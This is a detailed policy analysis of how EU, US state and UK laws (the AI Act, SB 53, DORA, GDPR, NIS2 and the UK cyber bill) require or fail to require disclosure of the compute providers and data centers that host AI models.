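The AI Office may also be able to inspect the data center itself. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can inspect a company's premises in some cases involving AI systems, which are products built on models. One such case is when the same company supplies both the model and the system. It is unclear whether a hall that a developer rents in someone else's data center would count as the developer's premises.

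The Commission first used its power to request information in late August. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety and security and another about training data and copyright. The safety and security requests covered "physical, human and AI-related risks", outside evaluations, and monitoring of models after release. The physical risks to a model are mostly risks to the data centers that hold it, so a full answer would probably include some information about hosts. But none of the public accounts mentions a request for hosts' names.

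The accounts differ on how many companies received each set. Mondaq gives more than 30 for the copyright group alone, while The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives more than 30 without splitting them by group. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice president responsible for technology, gave figures of about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Her figures add up to about 30, so Mondaq may have applied the total to one group.

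A developer that ignores a request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The fine gives developers a good reason to answer truthfully when asked about their hosts, but not to volunteer the names.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's *SB 53* succeeded the vetoed SB 1047 but left out its requirement that operators of computing clusters check their customers. According to the Legislature's official digest, *SB 53* places its main duties on "large frontier developers". A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a large one also has annual revenue above $500 million.

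A company that only rents out compute does not fit this definition well. Its chips perform the operations, but its customer decides to train the model and starts the run. A host that trained the model for the customer as a service would have a harder time arguing that the definition doesn't cover it. In that case, California and the EU could regulate different companies. If company X trains a very large model for company Y, and Y sells it under its own name, Y is the provider under the EU's definition. X appears to be the developer under California's because it did the training.

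SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer "by internal or external parties". This applies regardless of who owns the machines, so a developer that keeps its weights on rented servers has to consider those servers. But it can describe its practices in general terms, and it may redact details to protect trade secrets or security.

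Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model. It includes details such as the developer's website and the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers do not have to disclose the host or the amount of compute in it. SB 53 therefore makes more documents public than the EU does, but they contain less about compute than the EU's confidential form.

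According to the California Legislature, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These reports are not public. As in the EU, a host involved in an incident could appear in the report, but the state would not get a list of hosts in advance.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* treated New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, as a possible second major state law like SB 53. New York has since enacted it, with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register starting in November.

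Registration gives the state a list of developers, which California does not have. It appears to cover each developer's identity, owners and contact details. The state might therefore have a record of an investor with a large stake in a developer, but not of the cloud company that runs all its models. Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, could appear as an owner if its stake were large enough. Like SB 53, the act is aimed at companies that develop models, so a company should not have to register just because it rents out compute. A developer also remains responsible for its own security duties when it puts its weights on rented machines.

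Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of developers. An auditor checking how well a developer protects its weights would have reason to ask where they are stored and might want to see the hosting contracts, which could reveal more than a published framework does. But the state would learn the hosts' names only if the auditor included them in a report the state receives. A company that only rents out machines would not be the subject of the audit, so the auditor might need the developer's help to get into the host's data center.

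### What developers disclose voluntarily

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, describing how the model works and how they tested it. They have varied widely in what they disclose about compute. OpenAI withheld details of the hardware and training compute from its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety. In its 2024 Claude 3 model card, Anthropic named Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as the sources of its training hardware but did not give the amount of compute.

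Meta's model card for Llama 3, also from 2024, gave the number of GPU hours and the type of chip. It said Meta did the main training on its own clusters and some later work on "third-party cloud compute", but it did not name the third party. One of these three documents named the host and another gave the amount of hardware, but none gave both.

Naming a large cloud company also leaves out much of the chain. "Google Cloud" could mean a building that Google owns or, if the Reuters report about OpenAI is right, chips that belong to CoreWeave. Developers often reveal more when they announce a big contract than in the documents about their models, probably because a contract impresses investors. Because of data protection law, some also publish lists of sub-processors, which may include hosts.

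A voluntary statement can quickly go out of date. For example, a model card describes how a developer trained a model, and the developer may later move inference to a new host without revising the card.

### Should developers have to name their hosts?

The main reason to regulate only the developer is that it makes the decisions the law is meant to govern. It chooses what to train, tests the result and decides when to release it. The host may not know which model is on its machines. If both had safety duties, each could assume the other was handling a problem. It is simpler to hold the developer responsible and let it impose conditions on its suppliers by contract.

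Security is another reason to keep hosts' names private. A public list of every data center with a copy of a valuable model's weights would help anyone who wanted to steal them. The EU's code describes its registry as "secure" and "internal", apparently with this risk in mind. Developers may also not want competitors to know how much capacity they have secured and from whom.

These are good reasons not to publish an address for each copy of a model, but weaker reasons to withhold those addresses from a regulator, which already receives sensitive information about models and has to keep it confidential. A developer could also name its main cloud company without revealing the building, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

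To check a developer's account against the cloud company's figures, as Heim and colleagues proposed, a regulator has to know which cloud company to ask. For example, if a developer writes "N/A" in the EU's energy entry and says its host withheld the data, the AI Office needs the host's name to check this. It would still need the host's cooperation, since Article 91 covers only the developer.

The host's name could also matter in an emergency. The European Commission's *Article 93* page says the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses or has lost control of the model, the host may be the only company able to stop it. The Commission could ask the developer for the host's name, but an uncooperative developer may not answer quickly.

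The case for confidential disclosure to a regulator seems stronger than the case for publication. The extra work would be small for developers that follow the EU's code, since they should already know where their weights are. They could add the operator's name to each location in the registry and give the AI Office a copy of the registry with the Model Report. Developers that rent through several intermediaries would have more to do, because they would first have to find out who operates the machines.

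## How far down the chain must a customer track its provider's subcontractors?

Two European laws already require some customers to track their provider's subcontractors. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its rules extend to subcontractors because an outage at one of them could stop a bank from working. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any organization that handles personal data, and its rules extend to sub-processors so that the data stays protected wherever it goes. Both laws apply to a bank's chatbot that runs on rented chips, though neither is specifically about AI.

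### DORA's register

DORA has applied since January 17, 2025. It requires each financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for ICT (information and communication technology) services, which in practice means almost any digital service it buys on an ongoing basis. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the register as a group of linked tables that record who provides each service, what it costs, and which of the firm's activities depend on it. For the most important services, the firm also records how hard the provider would be to replace, whether the firm has an exit plan, and the date of the provider's last audit.

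One of the tables covers the supply chain. The company that signed the contract with the firm has rank 1, its subcontractors have rank 2, their subcontractors have rank 3, and so on with no upper limit. For each subcontractor, the firm must also record who receives its service. In the hypothetical chain from the first section, a complete entry for the bank's chatbot would look like this:

| Rank | Provider | Supplies |
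|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer D | The bank |
| 2 | Cloud C | D |
| 3 | GPU cloud N | C |
| 4 | Landlord L | N |

The register identifies companies by a standard code, usually the 20-character legal entity identifier. If 50 banks list N under different spellings, a supervisor can still match the entries. The bank must ensure, through D, that every subcontractor it lists has a valid code. It also records each company's ultimate parent and the country of its headquarters.

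The bank chooses the type of service from a list of 19, which includes IaaS and software as a service but has no category for AI. It would probably record a chatbot as software as a service. All the companies in a chain share one service type, so N would also appear under software as a service, although it only rents out machines. A supervisor who searched the registers for IaaS would miss N. The standard tables also have no column for chips, computing power or the name of a model. They could show that many banks depend on N, but not that the banks depend on it for AI.

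### Which subcontractors must appear

A firm has to list subcontractors only for services that support a "critical or important function". DORA defines this as a function whose disruption would materially harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. The firm makes this assessment itself. A chatbot that tells customers when branches open is unlikely to qualify, but a model that screens payments for fraud very likely would. If the bank decides that the function is not critical, it lists D and can usually stop there. (If D belongs to the bank's own corporate group, the bank must also list at least the first subcontractor outside the group.)

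For critical functions, the firm lists the subcontractors that "effectively underpin" the service. The European Commission includes every subcontractor whose disruption would impair the security or continuity of the service. This test depends on a company's importance to the service, so a landlord at rank 4 in the chain can matter more than a minor software supplier at rank 2.

The bank should probably list N whether or not C has a backup for it. If N runs the only copy of D's model, an outage at N stops the chatbot. If C could move the work to its own machines within seconds, an outage might go unnoticed, but a break-in at N could still expose the bank's data.

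L probably belongs in the register too. One of the 19 service types covers facilities, including energy, cooling and physical security, so a landlord can provide an ICT service without running any computers. A landlord that leased out an empty building and left those services to its tenant would be harder to include. Nvidia would not appear if it only sold the chips, because the list covers hardware only when a company supplies it as a service.

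The register will usually omit the cluster where D trains its next model. A fire there might delay the new version by months, but the bank's chatbot would keep running on the old one. The register is therefore much more useful for finding who hosts inference than who hosts training.

### Checks before signing

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* sets out how financial firms must handle subcontracting. It has been in force since July 2025 and covers only services that support critical or important functions.

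Before the bank signs with D, it must decide whether D may subcontract the service. If it allows subcontracting, it can sign only after concluding that D can choose and monitor subcontractors properly. D must also be able to identify all the subcontractors that support the critical function and tell the bank who they are. A developer that does not know whose machines its cloud company uses would have trouble meeting this condition.

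The bank then has to assess what would happen to it if a subcontractor failed, whether the subcontractor's location creates risks for the bank, whether anything would prevent an inspection, and whether the bank relies too heavily on one company. It must repeat these parts of the assessment periodically. It may use D's assessment of C or N, but it remains responsible if that assessment is wrong.

Companies in the provider's own group count as subcontractors. If C gets its chips from a sister company, the bank has to consider the sister company separately, even though they share a brand.

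### What the contract must contain

The contract between the bank and D must specify which services D may subcontract and on what conditions. It makes D responsible for its subcontractors' work and requires D to keep the service running if one of them fails. Where relevant, the contract must also give the location of any data that a subcontractor stores or processes.

The right of inspection may be the hardest term to obtain. Subcontractors must give the bank and its supervisors the same rights of access, inspection and audit that D gives them, so L would have to admit inspectors from a bank it has no contract with. This requires a clause in D's contract with C, another in C's contract with N, and another in N's lease. A large cloud that already serves many banks has good reason to offer such a clause, but a GPU cloud that mostly serves AI laboratories may never have needed one, and D may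 be too small a customer to insist on it.

### When a subcontractor changes

Suppose C has been running D's model on its own machines and now plans to move it to N's machines. If this is a "material" change, the contract must require D to tell the bank early enough for the bank to assess the risks. The contract also sets a notice period for the bank to approve the change or object. D can go ahead only if the bank approves or the period ends without an objection.

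If the bank thinks the risk is too high, it must object before the period ends and ask for modifications. The European Commission's regulation entitles the bank to contract terms that let it terminate if D:

- makes the change despite the bank's objection;
- makes the change before the notice period ends without the bank's approval;
- subcontracts a service that the contract did not allow it to subcontract.

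The regulation does not define "material" or set the length of the notice period, requiring only that it be reasonable. A notice period suits a planned move to a new data center better than a sudden shortage of chips. A cloud company can shift inference to another provider within hours, but a bank may want weeks to assess that provider. D would do better to name N in the original contract as a possible host, so that the bank can assess it in advance.

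The bank also has less control than a right to object suggests. C may have thousands of customers and is unlikely to cancel its contract with N because one of D's customers objects. D could try to keep the bank's work off N's machines. If D can't, the bank has to accept N or give up the chatbot. The regulation binds the bank directly, while D, C and N have these duties only if their contracts include them.

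### The deleted Article 5

The first draft of these rules went further, applying its requirements to the entire subcontracting chain behind a critical service. DORA had assigned the drafting to the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and securities markets. The agencies' own stakeholder groups thought the provisions on monitoring the chain might need changes, according to advice published by the European Banking Authority, or EBA (2024).

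The ESAs sent a revised draft to the Commission on July 17, 2024. Hogan Lovells' *Final report on DORA subcontracting RTS published* explains that the new Article 5 dropped the phrase "the entire ICT subcontracting chain". A financial firm's contract still had to let it identify the full chain behind a critical function, with no fixed limit on the number of levels. The firm also had to monitor the chain, but Dillon Eustace's *The European Commission Rejects the RTS on Subcontracting under DORA* notes that it could rely on information from its provider "where appropriate" instead of questioning each subcontractor itself.

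The Commission rejected the draft on January 21, 2025. According to the European Supervisory Authorities (2025), it objected that Article 5 exceeded their powers under DORA. DORA required them to specify what a firm must "determine and assess when subcontracting" these services, and the Commission considered rules on monitoring the chain to be outside that task. The three agencies did not contest this, and ESMA (2025), the securities markets authority, announced in March that they recommended no further changes.

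The Commission's objection was therefore a legal one. It did not find that monitoring the chain was impractical or unnecessary. The preamble to the final regulation even calls it "essential" that firms identify the overall chain, though a preamble has no binding force of its own. (The final regulation also has an Article 5, on material changes. Commentary from before 2025 usually means the deleted one.)

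The deletion had a limited effect. A bank still can't sign with a provider that can't identify the relevant subcontractors. It must also keep its register accurate, and DORA itself requires it to assess whether a long chain would prevent it from monitoring the service. When the ESAs accepted the deletion, they cited the duty to assess the chain and the duty to make sure that subcontractors have valid codes.

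The bank no longer has detailed instructions for monitoring the chain once the contract is running. If a bank learned N's name at the start and then relied on D to report any problems, a supervisor would now find it harder to say exactly what the bank did wrong. D still has to monitor its subcontractors and report to the bank, but its contract with the bank determines how much it reports.

### Providers that supervisors watch directly

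The registers also help the ESAs decide which technology companies to oversee directly. On November 18, 2025, the ESAs published their first list of "critical" providers, which named 19 companies. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the selection began with data from financial firms' registers.

Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that DORA bases the selection on four criteria. In simplified form, they are:

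- how badly a large failure at the provider would affect financial services;
- how important the firms that rely on the provider are to the financial system;
- how far those firms depend on the provider for critical or important functions;
- how hard it would be to replace the provider.

The third criterion includes firms that depend on a provider only through subcontracting. The ESAs could therefore designate N even if no bank had signed a contract with it.

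The EU's list of critical ICT third-party providers includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports that the list also includes data center operators, so a company that rents out data center space can qualify as well as a cloud company.

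Several of these companies host OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, but the ESAs did not select them for that reason. The ESAs did not designate OpenAI, Anthropic or any specialist AI cloud, such as CoreWeave.

CoreWeave's absence from the list has two plausible explanations. Banks may not have depended on it much for critical functions when they filled in their registers. Or they may have depended on it through other clouds without knowing, so it would have been missing from the data. The list alone does not show which is right.

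One of the three agencies supervises each designated provider and can demand information from it, inspect it and make recommendations, including about its subcontracting. If C is on the list, its supervisor can ask C directly whose chips it rents, instead of getting the answer through D and the bank.

### Sub-processors under the GDPR

The GDPR uses different terms for a similar chain. A controller decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, and a sub-processor does part of the processor's work. If customers type their names and account problems into the bank's chatbot, the bank is normally the controller and D is its processor. C and N each become a sub-processor when the conversations reach their machines.

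Article 28 requires D to get the bank's written authorization, either specific or general, before bringing in a sub-processor. With specific authorization, the bank approves each sub-processor for a particular task. If D asks to add N and the bank doesn't reply in time, D may not use N. With general authorization, the bank gives permission in advance, normally with a list of the sub-processors it has accepted. D must still tell the bank about any planned addition or replacement and give it enough time to object. D can go ahead if the bank doesn't respond.

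General authorization is much more practical for a developer with thousands of business customers, because the developer doesn't have to wait for every one of them to approve a new cloud company. But the customers then have to notice the change and object, and Article 28 does not specify what happens if they object. The contract has to deal with that, often by letting the customer leave.

D's contract with C must also impose the same data protection obligations that the bank imposed on D, and C's contract with N must do the same. If C fails to meet its obligations, D remains fully liable to the bank.

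### Does the bank need every name?

Article 28 does not explicitly specify whether the controller must know every company in the chain or only the first line of sub-processors. Denmark's data protection authority put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities.

The EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) says that the controller should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor "readily available at all times". This means a name, an address, a contact person and a description of the processing. The processor should supply this information unprompted and keep it up to date. The EDPB makes no exception for low-risk data, so the bank should be able to name N even if the chatbot only handles appointments.

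The EDPB concedes that Article 28 does not state this duty, and infers it partly from other duties that a controller could not fulfil without knowing the subcontractors' names. A customer can ask the bank who has received her data, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that she is generally entitled to the recipients' actual identities. To answer her, the bank may have to name C and N. The bank also needs to act quickly after a data breach at N. If D goes bankrupt or stops responding, the bank may have to contact C or N itself.

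The EDPB is less strict about checking these companies. The controller must always verify that sub-processors offer sufficient guarantees, but how thoroughly depends on the risk. It can build on information from its processor and need not collect every contract in the chain. A hospital that runs a model on patient records should check N much more thoroughly than a shop that uses a chatbot for delivery times needs to.

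According to HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend*, the EDPB opinion appears to place significant additional burdens on controllers. The opinion only interprets the law, so a court could read Article 28 more narrowly. But national authorities are likely to follow the opinion, and few companies would want to test a narrower reading in court.

### What the bank learns

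The two laws reveal different parts of the chain. The table assumes that every company gives truthful and complete answers:

| Party | DORA, if the chatbot supports a critical function | DORA, if it does not | GDPR, if the chatbot handles personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer D | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud C | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPU cloud N | Yes, if its failure would impair the service | No | Yes, if it handles the bank's data |
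| Landlord L | Probably, on the same condition | No | Probably not |
| Reseller R | No | No | No |
| Foreign laboratory | No | No | No |

L may be missing under the GDPR because a company that supplies only a building, power and cooling does not normally process the data inside the machines. R and the laboratory never appear because they are N's customers and do nothing for the bank.

For a chatbot that is not critical, the GDPR requires more disclosure than DORA because its rules don't depend on how important the service is. DORA requires more information about buildings and also covers services that involve no personal data, such as a model that analyses company accounts. Under DORA, supervisors receive a standard register that they can combine with thousands of others, whereas under the GDPR the subcontractors' names stay with the controller unless an authority or a customer asks for them.

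Under the GDPR, the bank also learns little about training. If D trains its models on other data, the training machines do not handle the bank's data, so their owner is not the bank's sub-processor.

### OpenAI's list

AI developers often publish their sub-processor lists online so that business customers can check for changes. In July 2025, OpenAI added Google to its list as a host for ChatGPT and for the interface businesses use to access its models. The list also included Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as cloud hosts. OpenAI has since signed other hosting contracts, so the list may have changed.

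The list disclosed more about hosting than most model documentation does. A business customer could see that its conversations might reach CoreWeave, a company it had no contract with. But the list did not show how the hosts were connected, so one entry for CoreWeave could cover both its direct sales to OpenAI and the capacity it reportedly supplies through Google. A bank filling in its DORA register would have to ask OpenAI whether CoreWeave was at rank 2, rank 3 or both.

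The list also would not show a customer which host processed a particular conversation or how the work was divided. A host that runs 1% of the traffic is listed the same way as one that runs 60%. The landlord at Abilene would not need to be listed if it never handles the data.

### Is tracking the whole chain workable?

Banks and technology companies objected strongly to the first DORA draft. AFME's *DORA* (2024), a response from the lobby group for Europe's wholesale financial markets, warned that the new rules on technology contracts could together affect thousands of arrangements per firm. Each large technology vendor may have many subcontractors, and a bank would spend time on minor ones instead of real risks. AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, called the scope "unworkable" without a threshold for importance.

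AFME also doubted that a bank could oversee companies it has no contract with. Subcontracts are usually confidential. If 20 banks supervised the same subcontractor, they might make conflicting demands on it. Some suppliers might stop serving banks, which would leave banks with fewer alternatives and make them less resilient.

The final rules met several of these objections. They dropped the first draft's requirements that a provider "involve" the bank in its subcontracting decisions where appropriate, and that the bank oversee subcontractors directly where possible. AFME had also asked the ESAs to concentrate on subcontractors that "effectively underpin" a service, as the register does, and the final regulation's preamble recommends this. The rules still require audit rights all the way down the chain, and AFME's complaint about interfering in other companies' contracts still has some merit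 on that point.

Supervisors worry that many banks may unknowingly depend on the same subcontractor. Five banks might buy chatbots from five developers, and those chatbots might run on three clouds. Each bank could reasonably believe that it had chosen a different supplier from its competitors. But if all three clouds rent chips from one provider, N, a failure at N could stop all five chatbots. DORA makes each bank assess its own concentration risk, but a bank can't see other banks' registers. Supervisors can, and they will notice N if enough banks have listed it.

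That depends on every company in between passing on the right names. Suppose each company correctly identifies its own supplier 90% of the time. The bank would learn about N in 81% of cases, because C and D must both answer correctly, and about L in only 73%, because that takes a third correct answer. These figures are invented, but they show why supervisors could underestimate dependence on companies at the far end of a chain even if most firms are honest and careful.

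AFME pointed out that subcontracting can also reduce concentration by spreading a service over more companies. This is true if C runs the model both on its own machines and on N's, but not if C depends entirely on N. A supervisor needs to know about N to tell the two cases apart.

Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates naming subcontractors from supervising them. Collecting the names takes fairly little effort, since each company already knows whom it pays, and the EDPB expects controllers to have the names anyway. Inspecting every company and reading every contract takes a lot of work, and AFME is probably right that it would often achieve little. AI hosting is also one of the easier cases. The chain behind a chatbot may have only three or four hosts, and each of them can interrupt the service.

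Confidentiality is a better reason for reluctance. C may not want its customers to know that it is short of chips, or that they could rent from N directly at a lower price. It would probably be more willing to tell a supervisor. AFME similarly asked authorities to use what they learn from critical providers before asking banks for the same information. One question to C could then replace hundreds of questions from banks. But this works only if C is on the list of critical providers. If D rents directly from a GPU cloud that the ESAs have not designated, the bank still has to ask D.

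## Which cloud companies and data centers must register with a regulator?

A bank that fills in its DORA register depends on its suppliers to pass on the names of their subcontractors. A regulator can avoid this dependence by making cloud companies and data centers identify themselves to it. The EU's main cybersecurity law already requires this, the UK Parliament is considering similar rules for data centers, and Singapore's parliament passed a licensing bill in October 2026.

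These laws are meant to prevent outages and break-ins, so they mostly concern who runs a service and how to reach them. A regulator may know a company's name but not where its machines are, or know about a building but not whether the machines inside train AI models, run them or just store files.

### Who counts as a provider under NIS2

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) sets minimum cybersecurity rules that each member state must put into its own law. Prighter's copy of the annex lists cloud computing and data center providers under "digital infrastructure".

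A cloud computing service gives customers remote, on-demand access to a "scalable and elastic pool" of computing resources that several users can share. According to the preamble, this includes infrastructure, platforms and finished software. GPU cloud N from the first section's hypothetical chain therefore qualifies, and developer D probably does too if it sells a chatbot over the internet. A reseller can also qualify, because the definition does not depend on who owns the machines.

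A data center service provides structures for housing, connecting and operating IT equipment, along with power and cooling. A landlord that provides these is covered even if it never handles customers' data.

A long lease of a dedicated cluster is harder to classify. Suppose a company puts 5,000 chips in L's building and rents them all to one developer for five years. L would have to register because it provides the data center. The chip owner could argue that it provides neither a data center nor a cloud service. The developer can't get more chips on demand and shares them with nobody, so the lease doesn't look much like a cloud service, although NIS2's preamble mentions private clouds. The chip owner might still count as a managed service provider, another category in NIS2.

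NIS2 normally applies only to companies of at least medium size. Under the EU's standard definition, that means at least 50 employees, or turnover and a balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. NIS2 has no threshold based on chips, electricity or training operations. An independent start-up with 20 employees, €300 million of chips and almost no revenue would count as small. Member states can include a smaller company in special cases, for instance if it is the only provider of an essential service in the country.

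### What providers have to register

Cloud and data center providers give their national authority:

- their name and type of business;
- the address of their main establishment and their other legal establishments in the EU;
- contact details;
- the member states where they provide services;
- the ranges of internet addresses they use.

Registered cloud companies and data centers must report changes to their details within three months. The national authority sends all details except internet addresses to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA keeps a registry that other authorities can consult on request.

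ENISA's registry lists companies, not individual data centers. A company with ten data centers in Spain under one subsidiary might register a single Spanish address. ENISA would know that the company serves Spain, but not where its machines are or who rents them.

A provider is regulated by the EU member state where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions, so an American GPU cloud whose European security team is in Dublin registers in Ireland even if all its chips are in Spain. The Spanish authority can take measures against it if Ireland asks for help. A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in a member state where it offers services.

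Authorities can demand further documents and inspect sites. For large providers, which NIS2 calls "essential", this includes random checks. For medium-sized ones, authorities act only when they have an indication of a violation. An inspector who reads N's disaster recovery plan might well learn that D's model depends on N. But these powers are for supervising cybersecurity, so using them to demand a list of every model in training would be hard to justify.

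Reporting an outage could also reveal a tenant. A provider has to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification. The final report covers the incident's impact, so if a fire at N took D's chatbot offline, N might have to mention the chatbot outage.

### Does the security duty stop at direct suppliers?

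Providers must manage the security of their supply chains, including their relationships with "direct suppliers or service providers". They have to consider each direct supplier's weaknesses and the general quality of their suppliers' products and security practices.

In the hypothetical chain, cloud C has to assess N, and N has to assess L. If N is too small for NIS2, the directive doesn't require it to check L. NIS2 doesn't explicitly require C to assess L or find out who L is, but these rules are a minimum, and C can hardly judge N's physical security without asking about N's building. Banks follow DORA's rules instead of NIS2's.

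C must send N's name to the authority only if the authority asks for it. The duty also covers only suppliers, so N can comply without learning anything about reseller R's customers.

NIS2 lets EU bodies and member states carry out a coordinated risk assessment of a critical technology's whole supply chain, and regulated companies then have to take the results into account. An assessment of GPU clouds could find shared weaknesses that no single provider would notice, but it wouldn't produce a permanent list of who supplies whom.

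### A developer with its own cluster

Recital 35 of NIS2 excludes data centers that a company owns and operates "for its own purposes". Recitals aren't binding, but this one fits the main text, since a company that runs a data center only for itself is not providing a data center service to anyone.

The exclusion clearly covers a developer that trains models on its own chips in its own building. If the developer rents space from L, it doesn't own the data center, and L must register. If the developer rents spare chips to another company, it no longer uses the data center only for its own purposes.

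It is less clear whether a data center used for inference is exempt, because the machines run the developer's own product but outsiders use it. The uncertainty matters less if the developer sells access to the model, because it is then probably a cloud provider anyway and would have to register as a company whether or not its data center is exempt.

| Developer D's arrangement | Who probably registers as a cloud or data center provider |
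|---|---|
| Trains on its own chips in its own building and sells nothing | Nobody |
| Also sells access to the finished model | D |
| Rents its spare chips to other companies | D |
| Puts its own chips in L's building | L, and D if it sells access to a model |
| Rents chips from N in L's building | N and L, and D if it sells access to a model |

The table assumes that every company is large enough to fall under NIS2. None of these registrations identifies a model or shows whether a cluster does training or inference.

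Selling access to a model can bring the developer's training cluster under NIS2's security rules. A registered company must protect the systems it uses for its own operations as well as those that serve customers. D would therefore have to secure its training cluster, and the authority could inspect it, even though the cluster is not listed in the registry.

A laboratory that only trains models might count as a research organization, which NIS2 covers separately. It would then appear on a national list of regulated organizations, but not in ENISA's registry of digital providers. The national authority would have the laboratory's name and internet addresses, but might have no record of its computing cluster.

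### The UK bill

The United Kingdom's current cybersecurity regulations, from 2018, cover cloud companies but not data centers. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would add data centers, which the government plans to class as an essential service.

The House of Commons finished with the bill in June 2026 and sent it to the House of Lords, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). By September it had reached report stage, one of the last steps there, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The government intends to bring the new duties into force through secondary legislation, not immediately on royal assent, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*.

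According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the bill covers data centers that serve other companies if their rated IT load is 1 megawatt or more, and data centers that a company runs only for its own needs if it is 10 megawatts or more. Rated IT load is the power that a site can supply to its computing equipment. The rules also apply to foreign operators that provide data center services in the UK.

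An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1 megawatt is enough for roughly 800 H100s, close to the 758 that matter under the US remote-access rule. The in-house threshold corresponds to roughly 8,000 H100s. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, that many chips would take a little over five weeks to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer could therefore train a model with that much computation at its own British site without reaching the in-house threshold. The bill still goes further than NIS2, which excludes in-house data centers of any size.

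Under the 2018 regulations, an operator that meets a threshold must notify its regulator, which for data centers would be Ofcom, the communications regulator. Because the thresholds apply to data centers rather than companies, Ofcom should learn about individual buildings, while ENISA may not. But the power rating of a 5-megawatt hall does not show whether it runs AI chips or stores a supermarket's stock records.

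Microsoft wants the bill to exclude data centers that a company runs only to deliver another regulated service, such as its own cloud. It reasonably objects that the company could otherwise face two sets of duties for the same operations. But if the cloud rules continue to register only the company, not its buildings, the exclusion could remove some of the largest AI sites from Ofcom's list.

In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed a "kill switch" amendment that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone used it as a weapon. The government resisted it. To use such a power, officials would need to know where the model was running. A list of large data centers would give them places to start looking, but it would not show which workloads each one runs.

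### Managed services and critical suppliers in the UK

The bill also covers some medium-sized and large managed service providers, which run IT systems for other organizations. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* identifies their regulator as the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority. A company that operates an AI cluster on behalf of its owner could fall into this group. The Information Commissioner's Office would then know about the operator, and Ofcom about the building that houses the cluster.

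Regulators could also designate a regulated company's supplier as "critical" if a disruption there would likely have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in the UK. For example, a regulator might designate N because several British clouds rent its chips. The government would set N's duties through separate regulations.

A regulator can't designate N without knowing that N exists. EU financial supervisors can look for companies like N in DORA's registers, but a British regulator would probably have to ask cloud companies who supplies them. N is also more likely to meet the test if its computers are used for inference rather than training. An outage might stop a hospital's AI service that day, whereas a delayed training run would have little immediate effect on the public.

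Amendments in the Lords could give the government far more information about suppliers. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the government proposed 64 of them. Lord Holmes, a critic of the bill, told the Lords that these would create a regime for high-risk vendors and let ministers require companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office before signing them. If the scheme covered contracts for AI chips or cloud capacity, officials would see who was supplying whom, and possibly for what purpose.

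The government may also obtain information in exchange for help with grid connections. Its Data Centre Covenant of October 2026 offers this help to "strategic" data centers that meet five tests, though it hasn't settled what counts as strategic. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) notes that the security test includes sharing information with the government and the National Cyber Security Centre. An AI developer that needs power quickly may be willing to disclose more under the covenant than the bill would require, although the covenant is not a register.

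### Two EU proposals

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would regulate cloud services sold to public bodies. It was still a proposal in August 2026, when Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) appeared. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) explains that the act would help public bodies judge whether a service has enough protection from foreign control. The act would create four "Union assurance levels", and public bodies would normally have to use services at level 1 or above.

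The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) require a level 1 provider to offer "full transparency around the use of subcontractors" but do not specify who should receive this information. The provider must also vet its subcontractors and keep overseeing them.

At levels 1 and 2, only a third party that contracts directly with the provider counts as a subcontractor. C would have to disclose N but not L. C might not have to disclose a sister company that supplies its chips, since a company in the same group may not be a "third party". DORA does count such companies. For technical support, the criteria also cover later rounds of outsourcing. They exclude hardware, so C would not have to name the maker of its chips.

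Level 1 providers assess themselves and publish a statement that they comply. An independent auditor checks providers at level 2 and above. ComplexDiscovery reports that the audit would cover all direct and indirect shareholders up to the ultimate owners. A provider must also tell the national authority about any material change that might affect its status, which could include a move to a new host.

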